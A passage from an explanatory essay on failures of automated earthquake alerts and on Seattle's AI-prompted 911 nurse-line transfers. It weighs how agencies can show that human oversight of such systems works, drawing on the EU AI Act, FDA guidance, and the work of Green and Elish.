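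In a paper in *Science*, Google later blamed limitations in its detection algorithms. When its engineers changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, the system generated top-level alerts for 10 million people, according to Geographical. The simulation shows that the phones had collected enough data for a much better warning. It is weaker evidence of how well the new algorithm would work in the next large earthquake, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. A fair test would use other earthquakes, including small ones that should not set off the loud alarm.

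A magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about nine hours after the first. The system estimated it at 6.1 to 6.3 and sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and almost four million "Be Aware" alerts, according to heise online's *Google*. Nobody could have reviewed either warning in time, but nine hours may have been long enough to review the rule for sending alerts. By then it was clear that the first earthquake had been far larger than 4.9, and Google could have lowered the magnitude needed for a loud alert in the region until the aftershocks died down, though this would have woken some people needlessly.

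### A warning for an earthquake that never happened

The opposite error occurred in the United States on 4 December 2025. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when there had been no earthquake. Phones went off hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a letter to the agency from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that it was the first entirely false alert the system had delivered because of a problem in the field.

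USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the error to five stations. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such false signals, but they were not enough.

Requiring several stations to agree protects against separate faults much better than against shared ones. In a hypothetical example, each of five stations has a 1% chance of giving a false reading. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five readings are false at once is 1 in 10 billion. If three of the stations share a link that has a 1% chance of making all their readings false, the chance rises to 1 in a million. Counting those three stations as one would protect better against shared faults, but the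 system might have to wait for readings from farther away, which would delay warnings of real earthquakes. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

The agency cancelled the alert quickly. A false alarm can cause panic or accidents and make people slower to react next time, but most of the harm from a missed alarm happens before anyone can correct the mistake.

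Neither failure is clear evidence about machine learning. USGS attributes the Nevada alert to problems with communications, sensors and safeguards. The reports on Google's paper attribute the other failure to detection algorithms, but don't identify any of them as machine-learned. A learned model would face the same problem if its training data contained few very large earthquakes, or no communications fault like the one in Reno.

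### Planning for what nobody foresaw

The case for reviewing a rule in advance is strongest when people can test it against many past events. The Bangladesh designers could compare forecasts with decades of river levels and ask residents when a flood becomes unbearable. Their rule also applied the same way on holidays and working days, whereas an official under pressure from a minister or a frightened mayor may treat two districts with the same forecast differently.

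The main objection to doing the review in advance is that designers can only write rules for situations they have thought of. The Türkiye and Nevada failures both support this objection. But an earthquake warning has to be automatic to be useful, so the objection is a reason to test such systems harder. Engineers can replay recordings of the largest known earthquakes, deliberately cut a communications link, and see what the software does.

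An agency with days to spare can combine a fixed rule with judgement by releasing preparation money automatically, since mistakes there cost little, and giving officials a few hours to veto the main payment. A veto doesn't help with floods that never reach a trigger, such as those in the 108 Nigerian areas outside the four where WFP had activated its plan. For those floods, an agency needs some money that isn't tied to a trigger and a person with the authority to spend it.

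## What must an agency do to show that a person is in control?

An agency that relies on human review to protect patients needs evidence that the review catches errors, because people who can overrule an AI may not know when they should. In Seattle, dispatchers can overrule an AI that suggests sending callers to a nurse instead of an ambulance, but the Fire Department has had little evidence of how well this works.

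### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle opened its nurse line in February 2022 to take pressure off ambulances and emergency rooms. Dispatchers transfer callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas who work for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, book an Uber or order an ambulance. At the launch, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected it could transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. Patients now travel by Uber more than 1,000 times a year, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026).

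Since December 2023, Corti's AI has monitored all of the city's 911 medical calls live. When a call seems suitable for the nurse line, the AI displays a message on the dispatcher's screen suggesting a transfer. The dispatcher makes the final decision, and the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring a message. The director of a health advocacy group told The Seattle Times that this safeguard would weaken if dispatchers had an incentive to agree with the AI.

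In a Corti press release (2024), the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with raising transfers by more than 50%. The department corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. Corti told the newspaper that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. The department had no comparison group, and its call load was growing anyway, so it is unclear how much of the increase the prompts caused.

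Some dispatchers transferred callers more often than others, and Sayre had hoped the prompts would make them more consistent. He later said this had not happened. The differences can even widen when every dispatcher transfers more callers. If one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another 10%, and both increase their transfers by 32%, the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 6.6. Sayre still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

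The increase also doesn't show whether the extra transfers were safe. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 callers, 30 of whom (3%) needed an ambulance, and now transfer 1,320, 53 of whom (4%) need one. The overall error rate has risen by only one percentage point, but 23 of the 320 extra transfers (about 7%) were wrong.

In May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. It also could not have known how long they waited for an ambulance, because the city stopped tracking ambulances ordered by the nurses when the nurse line opened. At the same time, the department changed AMR's contract so that these ambulances no longer had to meet the city's time standards. Most callers who reach the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance, as Beekman reported in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*.

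The best-known case of harm on the nurse line predates the live prompts. In 2022, a dispatcher transferred Pamela Hogan, aged 71, to the line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 again several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she died and whether the wait killed her. AMR settled the case in summer 2026. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly lists a death lawsuit among the consequences of the prompts. When Hogan called, the department used Corti's AI only to check completed calls. However, the contract terms that allowed her wait still apply to callers whom the AI now suggests transferring.

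A city technology officer warned the department in a 2019 memo that the AI could also introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, and nobody had addressed this when live use began, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). Experts have called for the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The city replied that dispatchers make the final decisions and are trained in fairness, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a machine-written summary. But even a fair dispatcher can correct a misheard word only if they notice it.

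Fire Chief Harold Scoggins stressed to a city council committee in September 2026 that the dispatcher decides. He said the nurse line helps because the department has too few vehicles for its growing number of calls. When asked about waits after a transfer, he said that these callers had minor problems and were "out of our system", and that AMR was responsible for tracking them, according to Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI.

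Councilmember Rob Saka said that people must remain in the loop "end to end in the journey", according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Seattle falls short of that standard because the department stops following the caller at the transfer. The committee's chair wants the city to track the waits. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract ends. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked for one.

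### Prompts to withhold an ambulance

When a dispatcher accepts a wrong prompt to send an ambulance, the crew finds out on arrival, and the centre can record a false alarm. But if the wrong prompt is to withhold an ambulance, no crew sees the patient, and the centre learns of the error only if the nurse recognises it, the caller rings back, or someone later traces what happened. A service that uses such prompts therefore has to look for these errors, for example by matching transferred callers to hospital and death records.

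The type of prompt also determines which calls a supervisor should audit first. The most dangerous errors are correct alerts that dispatchers ignore in a system like the Copenhagen trial's cardiac arrest alerts, and wrong suggestions that dispatchers accept in Seattle's. Letting dispatchers ignore prompts without penalty therefore protects patients in Seattle, where the worst result of ignoring one is an unnecessary ambulance trip, but it offers less protection against a missed cardiac arrest.

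The caller should also get an ambulance if the dispatcher does nothing. To withhold it, the dispatcher should have to take a deliberate step, such as recording that the patient is alert, breathing normally and free of chest pain. The reported prompts in Seattle suggest only transfers. The same software could also warn a dispatcher who is about to transfer a caller who sounds seriously ill, if someone first tested how well it recognises such callers.

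How accurate the suggestions must be depends on how quickly a nurse can correct a wrong transfer. Some cities have kept time standards for ambulances that nurses order, and automatically raise the priority of any ambulance that is delayed. Seattle does not track how long patients wait for these ambulances, so it can't work out how accurate its suggestions need to be.

### Records that test the review

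CONFIRE (2026), a dispatch agency for fire services in San Bernardino County, California, has published much better records of its own nurse line. Its software uses fixed rules instead of AI. The dispatcher asks scripted questions and assigns the call a code, and the software suggests transferring it to a nurse if the code is on a list. A dispatcher who doesn't transfer an eligible call has to choose a reason from a menu. The agency also tracks what happens to the callers it transfers, of whom there were 679 in April 2026.

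| Result of the transfer | Callers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Call ended before the nurse could finish | 111 | 16% |
| Nurse returned the call as an emergency partway through | 14 | 2% |
| Nurse finished and recommended an emergency response | 89 | 13% |
| Not an emergency, but the patient needed an ambulance for transport | 347 | 51% |
| No ambulance | 118 | 17% |

Of the 568 callers whose calls did not end early, nurses thought that 103 (18%) needed an emergency response and 465 did not. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, these transfers did more good than harm only if a wrong transfer did less than about 4.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good (465 ÷ 103). That is plausible if the nurses respond within minutes, but CONFIRE's report gives no waiting times. The nurses may also have been cautious. After a full assessment, they recommended an emergency response for 89 callers,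 28 of whom did not go to hospital by ambulance. Nobody knows how many of the 111 lost callers were in danger, and the agency cannot check whether callers follow the nurses' advice.

An override rate can overstate how much independent judgement dispatchers exercise, as the agency's menu of reasons shows. During the nurse line's opening hours, dispatchers kept 648 eligible calls, almost half of the total. They kept 524 of those because no nurse was available, and only 21 because symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath called for sending help at once.

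Even an override rate that counts only real disagreements does not show whether the dispatcher was right. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 1,000 suggestions to transfer a caller, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 100. The first rejects them roughly at random and stops about 5 of the wrong ones. The second listens carefully and stops 40. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the first transfers about 45 patients who need an ambulance and the second transfers 10. To tell them apart, a centre has to know what condition patients were in after both accepted and rejected suggestions. It could get this from ambulance records for the callers it kept, and from nurses and hospitals for those it transferred.

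Dispatch centres also use the "bounce-back" rate, the share of transferred callers who turn out to need an emergency response. Lavin promised that a talk called *AI Nudges* (2024) would explain how AI can increase transfers while lowering this rate, but its description gives no figures. Lavin led Corti's public safety business, according to the programme for another talk, *AI-Assisted 911 Call Diversion*. The rate can fall while more patients come to harm. If a centre goes from 100 transfers with 4 emergencies to 132 with 5, the rate falls from 4% to 3.8%, but one more patient with an emergency has gone to the nurse line. The rate also leaves out anyone who gives up before speaking to a nurse.

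Results by language group would test the concern in the 2019 memo. Bender and Muldowney argue in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that tests of speech software should also cover callers' ages and disabilities. If the software misses "chest pain" because of an accent, it may suggest a transfer for someone who needs an ambulance, but if it misses the signs of a minor problem, it suggests nothing and the caller gets an ambulance. CONFIRE avoids the mistaken transfer by treating a language barrier as a reason not to transfer.

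Such comparisons take a long time when the group is small. Suppose 5% of all transferred callers need an ambulance, but 10% of those who speak a particular language do. A centre would need about 185 transferred callers from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the group accounts for 2% of 8,000 transfers a year, reaching that number would take nearly 14 months. The centre could get an answer sooner, and without risk to callers, by running the software on recordings of past calls in that language and having bilingual clinicians judge which callers needed an ambulance.

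Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend keeping an auditable chain of records linking the source data, the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect. For a Seattle call, the chain would include the recording, the AI's suggestion, what the dispatcher thought before seeing it, the transfer, the nurse's decision, the ambulance's arrival time and the patient's condition. The city currently has no record of when an ambulance ordered by a nurse arrives. Nobody can judge the suggestion or the decision without knowing the patient's condition.

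### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, and triaging emergency patients. Three of the Act's articles cover most of what a dispatch centre would need to check.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements | Example in a dispatch centre |
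|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The company that supplies the system | Training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, with checks for bias | Test the model on the languages and accents of local callers |
| 14 | Mainly the supplier, through the design | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | Show which of the caller's words led to a prompt |
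| 26 | The agency that uses the system | Competent, trained overseers with authority; suitable input data where the agency controls them; monitoring; logs for at least six months | Check audio quality and follow up transferred callers |

The Act has an exception for some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. This exception would be hard to apply to a system like Seattle's, because the medical director publicly credited the prompts with a large increase in transfers. Article 26 also requires agencies to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Seattle used the prompts for more than two years without telling callers. A recorded message would delay every emergency call by seconds, so a dispatch centre might do better to inform the public in advance and tell transferred callers afterwards.

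None of the three articles requires overseers to catch a set share of errors. A centre could train its dispatchers, let them override every prompt and keep the logs, yet never measure how many wrong suggestions they accept. The Act also requires agencies to report serious incidents, including deaths to which an AI system contributed indirectly, but a centre that doesn't track what happens to its callers may never learn of such a death. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. AMR settled the Hogan case about four years after the call, and by then a centre that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the record of what its software suggested.

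Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency dispatch and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, European callers will have these protections only if an agency adopts them voluntarily or another law already requires them.

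### What American rules require

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but Congress exempted certain programs that advise health professionals. To qualify for the exemption, a program must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

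Under the FDA's guidance, software for time-critical decisions generally fails this condition because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its output. The 2022 edition gives the example of a program that alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis, which the FDA regulates as a device. A January 2026 revision relaxed other parts of the guidance, such as the treatment of software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but kept this position on urgent decisions.

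The FDA's test is stricter than the one Seattle's officials have applied. The officials point out that the dispatcher can reject a suggestion, whereas the FDA asks whether the user has the time and information to judge it. Software that shows a dispatcher only a message suggesting a transfer, while a caller is talking, would probably fail the FDA's test. It is unclear, though, whether the FDA would regulate Seattle's system. Corti could argue that the software sorts calls and does not diagnose or treat anyone. But if the software does have a medical purpose and dispatchers do not count as health professionals, the exemption could not apply.

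FDA regulation would also leave much of Seattle's problem unsolved. The FDA can require a manufacturer to show that a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, but it does not set ambulance waiting times or the terms of a city's contract with a nurse line.

The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* commits the city to auditable accuracy checks, evaluation for equity, and public documentation of its AI systems. A separate surveillance ordinance requires a review of some technologies that observe or analyse people. In June 2026, The Seattle Times reported that the city had not assessed the prompts under that ordinance. The Urbanist had earlier described a Fire Department test of Corti on non-emergency calls, but readers would not have learned from that description that the AI was listening to every 911 medical call. The city's commitments cover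 most of the missing evidence, so its main failure was in applying them. The Fire Department says it will be open about its use of AI from now on, and it is putting its note-taking pilot through the city's full review process.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with research on what people can do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

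1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research suggests that people are often poor at judging an algorithm's output, and that explanations do not reliably help.
3. The oversight therefore does not provide the protection that justified using the algorithm.
4. The rule still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and suppliers and officials can avoid responsibility for the results.

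Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. In Seattle, the department would have had to show before December 2023 that its dispatchers could recognise wrong suggestions. The council would have discussed the nurse line's waiting times before the prompts increased use of the line.

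The second step of the argument is debatable, because people sometimes oversee AI well, as the intensive care doctors in Festor's simulation did. But results vary so much between settings that an agency still needs the evidence about its own staff that Green demands.

A fire chief might object that if the prompts free ambulances for patients in cardiac arrest, people could die during a year spent gathering evidence. Dispatchers without AI also send some of the wrong callers to the nurse line, and do so inconsistently. An agency can answer both points by testing the prompts on past recordings, then introducing them on a random half of its shifts and tracking what happens to callers from every shift. It would get any benefit from the prompts as soon as the trial began, and would learn within months whether transfers were becoming less safe. Seattle has used the prompts for three years, long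 enough to have run several such trials.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for an accident even when that person had little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had contributed to both their lack of practice and the sudden handover.

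Seattle's dispatchers could end up in a similar position. Scoggins told the council that the decision rests with the dispatcher, and Corti told The Seattle Times that a trained dispatcher makes every determination under the department's protocols. Both statements may be accurate, but the dispatcher did not choose the AI's threshold, test it on different accents or agree to a contract without waiting times. If a patient died after a transfer, the dispatcher would still be on record as having approved the transfer.

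The comparison with the pilots has limits. A dispatcher talks to the caller throughout, can reject the prompt without penalty, and does not have to take over a failing machine in seconds. The dispatcher therefore has real control, and it would be wrong to excuse one who transferred a caller after hearing clear signs of a heart attack. People may also check a decision less carefully if they know they will never have to answer for it. The blame does not always fall on the nearest employee, either. Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR, although that case did not involve the live prompts, so it does not show how a court would treat a dispatcher who followed one.

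An agency can reduce the risk by assigning each party responsibility in advance for what it controls. Corti would be responsible for how well the model recognises different kinds of callers, the medical director for the threshold, the Fire Department for staffing and follow-up, AMR for how quickly its ambulances arrive, and the dispatcher for acting on what the caller said. After a death, investigators would have to examine all five, using records that each party had agreed to keep.
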